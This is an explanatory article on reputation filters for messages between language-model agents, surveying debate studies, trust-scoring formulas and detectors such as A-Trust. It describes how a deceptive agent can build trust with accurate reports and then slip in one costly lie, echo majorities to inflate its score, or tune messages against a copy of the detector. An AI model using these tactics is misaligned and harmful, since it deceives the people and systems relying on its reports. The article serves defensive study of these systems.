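# Reputation-based filtering of messages among language-model agents, and senders who earn trust in order to abuse it

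## What a reputation filter does with messages between agents

Reputation-based filtering uses a sender's record to determine how far to rely on its messages. The filter tracks how the sender's earlier messages turned out, condenses that record into a numerical reputation score, and uses the score to block, discount or label the next message. Online marketplaces have used similar systems since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to language-model agents, which are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks, often with tools such as web search, and pass their results to one another as text.

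In a small team of language-model agents, one might search the web, a second analyse what the first found, and a third pay invoices based on the analysis. The agent that writes a message is its sender, and the agent that must decide how far to rely on it is its receiver. Some messages are easy to check, since the receiver can run code or redo a sum. But a sentence such as "the supplier's revenue fell 4% last quarter" reads the same whether the sender found the figure or made it up, and a receiver that repeats the search to check it gains nothing from the division of labour.

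*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes almost exactly this team. An attacker who takes over the analysis agent can plant false findings. Agents further down the line cannot independently verify where the analysis came from, so the payment agent treats the findings as legitimate, and unauthorised transactions follow. Stated confidence is little help, because some systems prefer an agent that reports 95% confidence to one that reports 70%, and a compromised sender can report 95%.

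### Multi-agent debate

Much of the research on messages between agents uses multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that later work builds on. Each agent first answers alone. The system then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt, asks for an updated response, and repeats this over several rounds.

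In one example, two agents must work out how many gems a chest holds, given 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225 and the other 595. After reading the second agent's working, the first corrects its count of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. After another round, it reaches the correct answer, 595. With three agents and two rounds, debate reached 81.8% on arithmetic problems, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without any exchange. Those figures come from a 2023 ChatGPT model and are now out of date. Another observation from the same experiments has held up better: the agents were rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

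Gains over a plain vote have since been harder to find. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the majority after debate with the majority of the agents' first, independent answers and found limited improvement. It also estimated that after twelve rounds of debate, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, against 1.70 to 2.10 when each agent merely reconsidered its own answer. A receiver that sees three peers agree after such a debate has therefore seen little more than one independent opinion. Theory doesn't settle whether debate helps. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one account that proves conditions under which debate beats a majority vote, and another that shows debate among symmetrical agents doesn't change expected correctness.

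The agents in a debate are often copies of one another. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formalises a setting in which all the agents share one model and their answers differ only because of random sampling. Agents that run on the same model form a clone group and tend to make the same errors.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reputation system built for debate, divides the procedure into three phases: propose, debate and decide. It intervenes at the end, by controlling how much each answer counts. A filter could instead intervene while the agents are reading each other's answers, by controlling which answers reach which agents.

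### How far wrong peers move a receiver

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately a receiving agent answers questions when some of its peers are wrong on purpose. The receiver saw a multiple-choice question and the answers of five peers, each with a one-sentence reason. Between zero and five of the peers had hidden instructions to argue for a particular wrong option, and the rest tried to answer correctly. All six agents ran on the same model. The table shows the receiver's accuracy on science, mathematics and engineering questions with ten options each, so guessing would score 10%.

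| Peers arguing for the wrong option | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone, no peers | 46.8% | 42.2% | 37.3% |
| 0 of 5 | 53.8% | 42.5% | 38.2% |
| 1 of 5 | 51.0% | 42.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.8% | 40.8% | 34.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 41.2% | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 29.3% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 19.5% | 8.3% | 0.5% |

One or two wrong peers lower the receiver's accuracy fairly little. Accuracy drops steeply once wrong peers form a majority, and when all five are wrong, two of the three models do worse than guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, showed the same pattern. With GPT-4o peers, its accuracy fell from 97% to 21% on questions about gender whose text gave too little information to answer, where the right reply was that one cannot know. It fell from 94% to 58% on those whose text did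 contain the answer.

Accuracy depended on the length of wrong arguments as well as the number of peers making them. When a single wrong peer lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B dropped by about ten points on social-bias questions whose text contained the answer.

These figures probably overstate how easily a receiver gives way to its peers. The prompt told the receiver to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", so when it sided with five unanimous peers, it was partly following instructions. Newer models may also behave differently. The receiver had no memory of earlier questions, so it could judge its peers only by what they wrote and how many of them agreed. A reputation filter adds a record of which peers had been right before.

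### The filter as a loop

Suppose a filter scores senders from 0 to 1 and accepts messages from those with scores of 0.7 or above. A research agent with a score of 0.82 sends a figure for a supplier's revenue. The filter lets the message through, and the receiver uses the figure in a forecast. Some weeks later the supplier publishes its accounts, which gives the system feedback, meaning information about whether the message was right. The figure was correct, so the filter adds a success to the agent's record and raises its score, perhaps to 0.84. It uses the new score when the agent sends its next message. A wrong figure would have lowered the score, and enough wrong figures would have taken it below 0.7, at which point the filter would stop accepting the agent's messages. The formula for updating scores varies a good deal between systems.

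Systems also differ in how they divide the work between the language model and ordinary code. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate over repeated episodes. After each episode, an agent reads the public transcript and counts the events that speak for or against each counterpart. Code turns the counts into scores, which the agent can look up and is told to use unchanged. Zhang and colleagues update the record only after the group has fixed its answer, so the new scores affect only later tasks. In *DRF* (2025), a "dynamic reputation filtering" framework, Lou, Hu and colleagues score agents for honesty and capability and use the scores to select which agents take part. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) puts some of the filter inside the model, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach agents to recognize reliable peers.

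Reputation can steer agents towards better-informed peers without detectably improving their answers. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each, and only two of the passages held evidence for the question. Each agent chose whose answer to read before revising its own. All the agents were honest, and the system scored their choices against the correct answers. Agents that carried over a record from 40 earlier questions chose peers with evidence more often than agents that started afresh, by 4.9 percentage points of all choices on one model and 4.1 on another. The quality of the final answers did not detectably change on either model.

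### Older reputation systems

The loop is older than language models. On eBay, buyers and sellers who would never meet left comments about each other after a sale, and later buyers could read them. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser examined the site's data from 1999. Traders gave feedback more than half the time, even though they could read others' comments without writing any, and the feedback was almost always positive. A trader's profile predicted future performance, but eBay's net score was far from the best predictor available. Peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchange files directly, had to pass trust from machine to machine. If one machine had good experience with a second, it gave some weight to the second's experience with a third. Researchers on software agents later combined an agent's own dealings with witnesses' reports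 in general models of trust.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that reputation methods from marketplaces carry over to debate. Marketplace ratings judge the result of a deal between two parties, whereas a debate yields a single combined answer and nobody observes what each agent contributed. An attack on a debate can also produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable, and then the outcome does not show which agents were honest. The first objection seems more basic, since without feedback on individual senders there is no record to score.

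### Judging the message and judging the sender

A reputation score contains no information about the particular message being filtered. If a sender with a score of 0.82 sends one true figure and one false one, the filter accepts both. Checking the message itself can sometimes settle whether it is correct. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ten agents have to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19, so the centre is (3, −1). Suppose three malicious agents with high scores answer (3, 1) and the other seven answer correctly. A vote weighted by past reputation alone returns (3, 1) if the three agents' combined weight exceeds that of the other seven, but anyone who does the algebra can see the error. MiniRep therefore estimates the quality of each current answer and adjusts the sender's historical weight before combining the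 answers.

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) also combines the two operations. Its system scores each message on six dimensions, using a language model's attention patterns (the weights with which the model relates the words of a text to one another). It also keeps a timestamped record for each agent, so that it can flag, restrict or isolate one that repeatedly falls short. An archive of old messages could not replace this record, because replaying old dialogue does not by itself reveal which peer was correct, as *Σ-Mem* (2026) points out. That paper distinguishes a memory of content (what happened) from a memory of reliability (who can be trusted and under what conditions).

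A receiver that can easily check a message has little need for the sender's record. Reputation matters most for claims the receiver cannot test in time, such as the supplier's revenue. For those claims, the filter works only if the sender continues to behave as it did before.

### A sender that behaves well until a lie pays

Suppose the research agent reports prices and revenues accurately for six weeks, and its score climbs to 0.95. Then, on the day the payment agent is due to settle a large contract, the research agent passes on one invented figure. The filter accepts the message because 0.95 is above the 0.7 threshold. No step of the loop has malfunctioned, and the false figure got through because the agent's earlier reports were accurate. Feedback on the figure arrives only after the payment agent has sent the money.

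A strategic sender knows that the filter scores its record and chooses when to be truthful accordingly. The plan in this story is a build-then-exploit attack, which doesn't require a scheming model. The agent's operator may have intended the switch from the start, or an outsider may have taken over an honest agent in the sixth week and inherited its score. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, a malicious agent may behave honestly to build its reputation and begin attacking at any moment. They call this an on-off attack, but that name is better kept for a sender that alternates reliable and false messages so that its score stays high enough throughout.

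### What a filter takes for granted

Zhang and colleagues state some of their assumptions outright, among them that each agent keeps one identity across tasks and that the system knows which agents run on the same model. A filter that relies on reputation scores generally needs more than that:

- Identities persist, so a sender cannot shed a bad record by returning under a new name.
- A sender's past conduct predicts its future conduct.
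- The system can observe how a message turned out and trace the outcome to its sender.
- Tasks are comparable, and so are their stakes, meaning what is lost if a message is false and the receiver believes it.
- Those who rate senders do so honestly.
- Senders make their errors independently, so agreement among them counts as evidence.
- Receivers act on the score.

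## Choosing the evidence on which senders are scored

To keep a record of senders, a filter needs a way to determine how their messages turned out. Claims about a company's finances can be checked once it publishes its accounts, but most messages between agents can never be checked so clearly, so designers use other evidence. They have a second model assess the message, compare the message with the group's conclusion, collect ratings from other agents, or examine a model's internal activity as it reads the message. This evidence is usually available sooner than the truth and takes less effort to obtain. Each kind also gives a sender some way to earn a high score without being reliable.

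### Known answers and executable tests

The most direct feedback compares a message with a correct answer. A system can check a sum against an answer key, match a factual claim to a document, or run a program through unit tests, which are small checks that code returns the expected output for a given input. This is easy in an experiment, where researchers can choose questions with known answers.

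Outside experiments, somebody has to write the tests or work out the answer key, and a system that already has the answer doesn't need the sender's message. In practice, the checks either cover a sample of questions or arrive late, as the supplier's accounts do. The filter then has to extrapolate from the messages it could check to those it couldn't. A research agent may report share prices perfectly but estimate private companies' revenue badly, and a record built on share prices won't reveal this. A strategic sender can exploit this by telling the truth whenever it expects a check. Tests also cover only what their writers thought of, so a program can pass all of them and still contain a back door.

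### Does a debate hide what each sender contributed?

Seeing what a sender said and knowing whether it was true are separate problems, which Zhang and colleagues conflate when they object that a debate shows only the combined answer and so gives no feedback on individual senders. In their paper's threat model, the client and all the agents see every submitted proposal. Two of the paper's three datasets cover competition mathematics and Python programming, where an evaluator can mark each agent's proposal separately. In the example of the circle whose centre is (3, −1), anyone with the answer key can mark seven agents right and three wrong, whichever answer wins the vote. The main experiments also replay stored proposals without debate, so each answer is entirely its sender's own work. In settings like these, individual feedback is available to anyone willing to check each answer.

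The argument is stronger once agents have read each other's answers. Suppose an agent wrongly argues for (3, 1) in the first round, persuades two peers, and then corrects its own answer to (3, −1). Scoring the agents on their final answers would credit the one that caused the error and penalise the two it misled. Keeping the first-round answers would reveal the original mistake but not how much it influenced the others, so some systems learn credibility weights from estimates of each agent's contribution.

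Zhang and colleagues are also right that many questions have no answer key. In those cases, the system still knows who made a claim but not whether it is true. They replace the missing feedback with agreement among proposals and a small verifier model. Because this method works without the correct answer, it has the weaknesses of both kinds of evidence.

### Verifiers and judge models

A verifier scores each message for correctness. In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, Gou and Liu (2026) use an external tool where the task allows it, such as a unit test or a match against retrieved evidence. For other tasks, they propose a separate language model that reads the sender's reasoning and scores it.

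Each judgement requires a model call, and the judge has only general knowledge and whatever the sender wrote. It can catch an agent that miscounts emeralds, but it can't tell whether a supplier's revenue fell by 4% or 6% without access to the accounts. A sender can therefore do well by writing plausible, thorough messages and lying only about facts the judge can't look up. A judge that runs on the same model as the sender may also accept the sender's honest mistakes.

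### Agreement with the majority

Agreement is the cheapest evidence of all, since the system has already collected the answers. Gou and Liu combine it with the verifier's mark. Their system, DySCo, uses trust to help decide which agents exchange messages and how much each answer counts in the final vote. After each round it updates an agent's trust T by the rule

T′ = λT + (1 − λ)(ρV + (1 − ρ)A)

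where V is the verifier's mark, A is the agent's agreement with the majority, λ sets how much of the old trust carries over, and ρ sets the balance between verifier and majority.

Suppose λ is 0.8, ρ is 0.5, and two agents both start with a trust of 0.6. One gives a correct answer that nobody else shares. The verifier gives it a V of 0.9, but A is 0, so the agent's trust falls to 0.57. The other agent joins a wrong majority. The verifier gives its answer a V of only 0.4, but A is 1, so its trust rises to 0.62. When ρ is 0.5, a lone dissenter can at best match a member of the majority, and only if the verifier gives the dissenter the maximum score and the other agent zero. A larger ρ would protect dissenters better, but only to the extent that the verifier is reliable.

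We can learn little from the experiments about how good this evidence is. Gou and Liu tested six agents running GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, on 300 questions from each of three datasets, with no attackers. In one comparison, each agent listened to two peers, chosen either for their past trust or at random. Choosing by trust raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.8% in mathematics, from 74.5% to 75.6% in logic and from 81.8% to 83.1% in commonsense questions. Those gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs with random peers. The full system did better, at 84.3% in mathematics, but it also used confidence, disagreement and the relevance of each peer to the task.

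Gou and Liu warn that an agent that is right early on by chance, or merely sounds confident, may gain trust and crowd out the others. They describe DySCo as a way to reduce communication overhead and advise against treating it as a general test of factual correctness.

A sender can earn a good agreement score without knowing anything, by waiting until it can see which answer is winning and repeating it. This adds nothing to the group's information, but it builds a record that the sender can later use to get a lie believed.

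### When one agent holds the true evidence

Agreement with other senders is least useful as evidence about a sender who has information the others lack, which is also when the group most needs that sender. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks in which agents have such information. In one, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill has only a school with little privacy. Only one agent knows that the river has risen almost to the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two know facts about a fire and a supply truck that bear on the tunnel. Together, the facts favour North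 Hill.

Across 15 models, groups whose members each held part of the evidence reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%. The agents could use the private facts once somebody mentioned them, but they tended to settle on what everyone already knew before that happened. The tasks exaggerate how often this would happen in ordinary work, since the researchers kept generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 agents mostly failed with partial facts and mostly succeeded with all of them. None of the agents was lying. If one agent works out the danger and holds out for North Hill while the other three choose West City, an agreement score counts the three wrong agents as successes and the only correct one as a failure.

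Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) included a lying agent in their experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed*. Each of their 120 stories follows an object as people move it. Five agents see different parts of the sequence and have to work out where the object ended up. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Two of the agents, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move. In the honest version, both report it. In the deceptive version, Lucas still tells the truth, but Hannah supports a false account in which the turnip ends up in the bottle.

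The researchers ran every story in both versions on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, which gave 360 runs of each version. They counted how often at least three of the four agents other than the one in Hannah's role settled on the true location. This happened in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest and 14.2% when one lied. About half of the failures in runs with a liar ended in a majority for the false location, and the rest ended in no consensus.

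Roughly 155 of the 360 deceptive runs ended with a majority for the lie, and 51 ended with a majority for the truth. An agreement score would therefore have rated the liar above the honest witness about three times as often as the reverse.

Lucas's evidence reached the three agents who had not seen the last move, and they referred to both testimonies at similar rates, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's location and only 25.4% the honest witness's. This was somewhat reasonable, because the instructions told the agents that a last sighting might be only an intermediate stage, and in a third of the stories the liar invented one further move. An agent with no other evidence could accept both accounts and conclude that the honest witness had missed the last move. A record of who had been right in earlier stories might have helped, provided the record wasn't based on agreement.

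False testimony also misled the group after the agent that gave it had left. In a variant on GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. When it left without testifying, the remaining four agents reached the correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories (77.5%). When it gave false testimony before leaving, they did so in only about 31%. Honest agents kept repeating the false claim, and a system that counts agreement would treat each repetition as further support unless it traced them all to the same source.

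Yan and colleagues also added three observers who, much like a judge model, had no first-hand evidence. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90% across the whole group, but majorities for the truth fell too. The observers were cautious about both testimonies. A judge like this can stop a filter from crediting a liar, but it will often also withhold credit from the honest witness.

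### Ratings by peers

Instead of counting votes, a system can ask agents to mark each other's work. Lou and colleagues do this in DRF with what they call a rating network. In each round, every agent proposes a solution and scores the solutions that the others proposed in the round before. No agent rates itself. After several rounds, the system works backwards through the ratings and gives agent *i* a task score

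wᵢ = Σⱼ φⱼ wⱼᵢ

where wⱼᵢ is the mark that agent *j* gave agent *i*, and φⱼ is the weight of agent *j* as a rater. This weight is proportional to e raised to the power of the rater's own reputation, so a rater with a reputation of 0.9 counts for about 2.2 times as much as one with 0.1.

The task score w then changes the reputation r, which starts at 0.5. If w reaches a set threshold, r rises by 0.1 × w × (1 − r). Otherwise, r drops by 0.1 × w × r, so among scores below the threshold, a worse answer lowers reputation less. For example, with ratings from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 0.5 drops to 0.475 if its task score is 0.5, but only to 0.495 if its score is 0.1. But Lou and colleagues write that lower scores bring larger declines, so the printed equation may contain a mistake.

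With 18 agents to choose from, DRF solved 92.9% of programming problems, against 88.3% for DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also evaluate each other. On logic puzzles, DRF scored 70.5% against DyLAN's 66.2%. But the "malicious" agents were given prompts that assigned them low ability and described their answers as "mostly incorrect". They didn't save their errors for important tasks. The experiments show that peers can pick out consistently poor work in code and puzzles, where a competent rater can often find the mistake by reading the answer.

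Peer rating takes a lot of computation because every agent has to read and mark the others' work. Like a single judge, the raters also miss errors they don't know enough to catch. DRF's rating prompt reserves marks of 80 to 100 for very precise and comprehensive answers, but an invented revenue figure can also come with precise detail. DRF then stops checking an agent's reputation once it is above 0.9. An agent that starts at 0.5 and earns a task score of 0.9 every time reaches that threshold in 18 rounds and could then begin to lie.

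Peer rating also needs raters who are honest and have dealt with the sender. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this holds in practice for ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an AI agent on a public blockchain and lets the agent's clients post ratings of it. Between January and May 2026, the registries on three blockchains collected over 150,000 feedback records. A record can optionally include proof that the client paid for a service, but few ratings link to an interaction that anyone can verify.

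The ratings are also hard to combine because reviewers choose their own labels for what a number measures. One may be rating how often an agent is online and another how often it succeeds. The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but new ratings cost very little. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

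### Signals inside the receiving model

The last kind of evidence is the activity inside a language model while it reads a message. *To trust or not to trust* presents A-Trust, a method based on attention. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, and each head determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. The paper reports that unreliable messages attract more attention overall than reliable ones, and that different heads respond to different faults.

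A-Trust looks for six faults, one for each of its dimensions of trustworthiness: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of language. To train it, the researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, each of which either violated exactly one dimension or was sound. The method then works as follows:

1. The system gives the message to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, together with the task, an agent profile and the earlier messages.
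2. For each of the 32 heads in each of the 32 layers, it takes the attention that the last token pays to every token of the message and computes the geometric mean.
3. It averages each head's values over the layers, which leaves 32 numbers for the message.
4. Six logistic regressions, one per dimension, convert those numbers into six probabilities of a violation.
5. If any probability exceeds the threshold for its dimension, the system flags the message and withholds it from the receiver.

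The paper compared A-Trust with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model, and with GPT-4o rating messages on the same six dimensions. The table gives the range of results across four datasets, three communication structures and four attacks. A false alarm is a flagged message on a question that the group answered correctly with no attacker present.

| Method | Malicious messages flagged | False alarms | Seconds per message |
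|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 43–65% | 2–6% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 50–68% | 4–10% | 11.71 |
| A-Trust | 77–90% | 7–10% | 0.41 |

A-Trust needs access to the internal values of the model that reads the messages. Commercial providers rarely offer this access, but a model other than the receiver can do the reading. When Llama read messages between GPT-4o agents, A-Trust still flagged 79% to 89% of the malicious ones.

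A-Trust's effect on the group depended on the attack. In one attack, an attacker rewrote messages in transit to make the group refuse its task. Among four fully connected agents answering physics questions, A-Trust cut refusals from 94.6% to 23.5%. Another attack inserted errors into an agent's messages and pushed the group's error rate to 74.5%. A-Trust lowered it to 49.1%, not far above the 42.6% error rate with the filter running and no attack.

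The system also logs every flag in the sender's record. If more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries count as violations, it removes the agent. In the tests, this rule removed every compromised agent and no honest ones. It nearly eliminated the attack that provoked refusals. On one set of general-knowledge questions, that attack succeeded 90.3% of the time without a defence, 20.8% with the message filter and 1.8% with removal. Removal barely affected the error-inserting attack on physics questions, where the error rate went from 49.1% to 48.8%.

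All four attacks were persistent, and the 80% rule is suited to catching persistent attackers. If a sender lies in every other message, and A-Trust flags 85% of its false messages and 8% of its true ones, fewer than half of its messages count as violations and it stays in the group indefinitely. A sender that has behaved well for 20 queries could send 16 flagged messages, one per query, before the 17th triggered its removal.

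*To trust or not to trust* discusses such a sender in an appendix, which calls the tactic "trust camouflage", but doesn't test one. It argues that the message filter would stop the harmful content and that the record would expose the sender soon afterwards. It also dismisses attackers who tune their messages to get past the filter, arguing that they would need access to the trust scores. That seems too quick, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and the paper links to its code and training data, so an attacker could train a copy and practise on it.

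If a build-then-exploit attack needs only one lie, only the message filter can stop it. An invented revenue figure can be clear, relevant, consistent and well written, so only the filter's factual test can catch it. That test is also the filter's weakest, wrongly flagging 33% of messages that contain no factual violation, compared with 2% to 10% for the other five dimensions. When the test is inconclusive, the system uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the claim with Google Search, but a search can't confirm or refute a figure that the supplier hasn't published yet.

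## Turning a sender's record into a score

Once a filter has marked a sender's past messages as good or bad, it has to turn those marks into a number. The obvious score, the share of messages that were good, works poorly when the record is short, because a sender with a single good message would score 1.0, the same as one with a thousand good messages and no bad ones. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a score that accounts for the length of the record. The score was designed for online trade, and some recent systems for language-model agents use versions of it.

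### The Beta score

The method assumes that a sender has some unknown probability p of sending a good message. Before the sender has sent anything, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose it then sends r good messages and s bad ones. The chance of getting that record from a given value of p is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, so values of p that fit the record well become more likely than values that fit it badly. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and its mean is the reputation score:

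score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score is the number of good messages plus one, divided by the total number of messages plus two. This is the same as starting every sender's record with one good message and one bad message.

The table shows how a newcomer's score rises past the running example's threshold of 0.7 if all its messages are good. The last column gives the probability, under the same beta distribution, that the sender's p is below 0.7.

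| Good messages so far | Score | Chance that p is below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 49% |
| 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 34% |
| 8 | 9/10 = 0.9 | 4% |
| 40 | 41/42 ≈ 0.976 | less than one in a million |

The newcomer passes the 0.7 threshold after two good messages, with a score of 0.75, when there is still a one in three chance that it isn't reliable enough. A sender with 29 good messages and 9 bad ones also scores 0.75, but that score is based on 38 messages instead of two. A cautious designer could therefore require the chance in the last column to be small, instead of comparing the score with 0.7. The Beta score also rises faster than DRF's, which takes 18 strong rounds to reach 0.9.

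Marks can be partial. Jøsang and Ismail let a half-satisfactory transaction add 0.5 to both r and s. They also suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a trader can't build a reputation mainly on trivial ones.

The derivation assumes that p is the same for every message. This is a reasonable approximation for a sender that makes honest mistakes at a steady rate. But a strategic sender has no fixed p, so its score of 0.976 after forty good messages isn't the probability that its next message is true.

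### Newcomers and blocked senders

A starting score of 0.5 puts every newcomer below the example's threshold, so the filter blocks a newcomer's first two messages. Unless the system checks blocked messages too, the newcomer's score stays at 0.5 and the filter never delivers its messages.

An honest sender can get stuck in the same way after a mistake. With two good messages and one bad one, its score is 3/5, or 0.6. Two more good messages would raise it to 5/7, or about 0.71, but they count only if the system checks them while the sender is blocked. Checking a blocked message takes as much work as checking any other, and the receiver doesn't get to use the result. Checking only a sample of blocked messages would reduce the work but slow the sender's recovery.

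Another option is to let newcomers in, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*. Their system, RAPS, is modelled on ad-hoc networks, in which devices connect to each other without a central controller. Each agent scores a peer by estimating the probability that the peer will misbehave, so a higher score is worse. The score starts at 0.5, and an agent stops passing work to a peer whose score reaches 0.7. At the paper's settings, a newcomer's first bad message raises its score to 0.68 and a second raises it to 0.77, which shuts the newcomer out.

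RAPS doesn't solve the problem of how a blocked peer recovers its standing. In its printed algorithm, an agent evaluates only peers it has passed work to, so it collects no new evidence of its own about a peer it has blocked. Good reports from other agents might still restore the peer's standing.

### How fast old evidence fades

A sender's reliability can change, for instance when its operator replaces the underlying model. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply r and s by a forgetting factor λ before adding each new mark. If λ is 1, all marks keep their full weight, and if λ is 0, only the latest mark counts. If λ is 0.9, a mark ten messages old counts for about a third as much as a new one.

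Forgetting limits how high a score can go. With λ at 0.9, the record holds at most ten messages' worth of evidence, so even a perfect sender cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.917. With λ at 0.5, the maximum is 0.75. If λ were below 0.25, no sender could reach the example's threshold of 0.7.

RAPS also uses a factor of 0.9, but it applies the factor to the two starting messages as well as to the real ones. Forgetting therefore raises the score of a consistently good sender, whereas in Jøsang and Ismail's version it lowers it. After forty good messages, a sender's estimated reliability is 0.998 in RAPS (before any reports from other agents), 0.916 in Jøsang and Ismail's version, and 0.976 with no forgetting. A designer who adds forgetting to limit high scores, or to defend against senders that rely on an old record, needs to check which version the code implements.

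In both systems, old evidence fades only when a new mark arrives. A blocked sender that nobody checks therefore keeps its bad score indefinitely. If evidence faded with time instead, Jøsang and Ismail's score would drift back towards 0.5, which is still too low to pass the example's threshold.

### Dividing credit for a joint answer

The Beta score needs a mark for each message. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start instead from a mark for the team's final answer and divide it among the agents. Each agent begins with a credibility C, typically 0.5. After each question, a judge model gives the team's answer a reward R between −1 and 1, comparing it with the correct answer when there is one. The system then updates each agent's credibility by the rule

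C′ = C × (1 + η × k × R)

where k is the agent's contribution to the answer and η sets how fast credibility changes. Suppose η is 0.1 and the team gets a question wrong, so R is −1. An agent that started at 0.5 and contributed 40% of the answer drops to 0.48. An agent that contributed nothing keeps its score.

Contribution measures how much an agent influenced the answer, for better or worse. When the agents answer without communicating and a formula combines their answers, Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly. For every subset of the other agents, the system compares the reward for their combined answer with and without the agent in question, then averages the differences. Shapley values add up to the team's reward, which is negative after a wrong answer, so the system must convert them into shares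 that add up to 1 before using them in the update. Otherwise two minus signs would cancel, and the agent responsible for the mistake would gain credibility.

Once agents talk to each other, Shapley values become impractical, because the system would have to rerun the conversation for every subset of agents. Instead, a judge model reads the log and estimates each agent's contribution. In principle, the judge can catch the agent that talks two peers into (3, 1) and then corrects its own answer, because the log records whose answers changed and when.

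The judge sometimes assigns blame poorly, even in an example that Ebrahimi and colleagues use to illustrate the method. The correct option is B, and the team answers C. The judge assigns no contribution to the two faithful agents, so they aren't blamed. But an agent that answered C throughout gets only 20% of the contribution and keeps a credibility of 0.5139, the highest of the five.

The example also includes a step missing from the printed rule. Under that rule, an agent with zero contribution should keep its score, but one such agent rises from 0.4841 to 0.4940. The numbers fit an η of about 0.1, followed by a rescaling that keeps the total of the five scores constant. If so, credibility is relative, and an agent can gain because its teammates lose. If every agent became less reliable at once, the average score wouldn't change, so a fixed threshold such as 0.7 would be a poor test of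 reliability.

In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. For each question, the system drew six random links between agents to decide who could read whose answers. A coordinator model then wrote the final answer with or without the credibility scores. The table gives the team's accuracy with the scores and, in brackets, the gain in percentage points over the same coordinator without them.

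| Model used by the agents | School arithmetic | Multiple-choice mathematics and statistics | Open-ended research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 52.0% (+51) |
| Mistral 7B | 12.0% (+6) | 21.0% (+9) | 86.0% (+14) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43.0% (+25.5) | 59.0% (+17) |

Telling the coordinator the scores clearly helped, but a plain majority vote did even better on the arithmetic problems, although most of the agents were adversaries. The majority could still be right because adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer after reading what the honest agents had written. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy with credibility scores stayed at about 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial, while the coordinator without scores never exceeded 24%. However, 31% is only about six points above the 25% expected from guessing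 among four options.

The results also depended heavily on the judge, which was GPT-4o mini in the main experiments. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced it, accuracy on arithmetic with Qwen2.5 agents fell by 54%. On programming problems, GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work. In a sample of 50 of these problems, a single agent solved 32% before any communication, while the team with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%.

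### Combining reports from other agents

A receiver may have no history with a sender that other agents have known for weeks. It could use their reports instead of starting the sender at 0.5, but it then has to decide how far to trust the reporters.

Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reporter's own record. Suppose the reporter has R good marks and S bad ones, and it reports r good messages from the sender and s bad ones. The receiver then adds

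2Rr / ((S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R)

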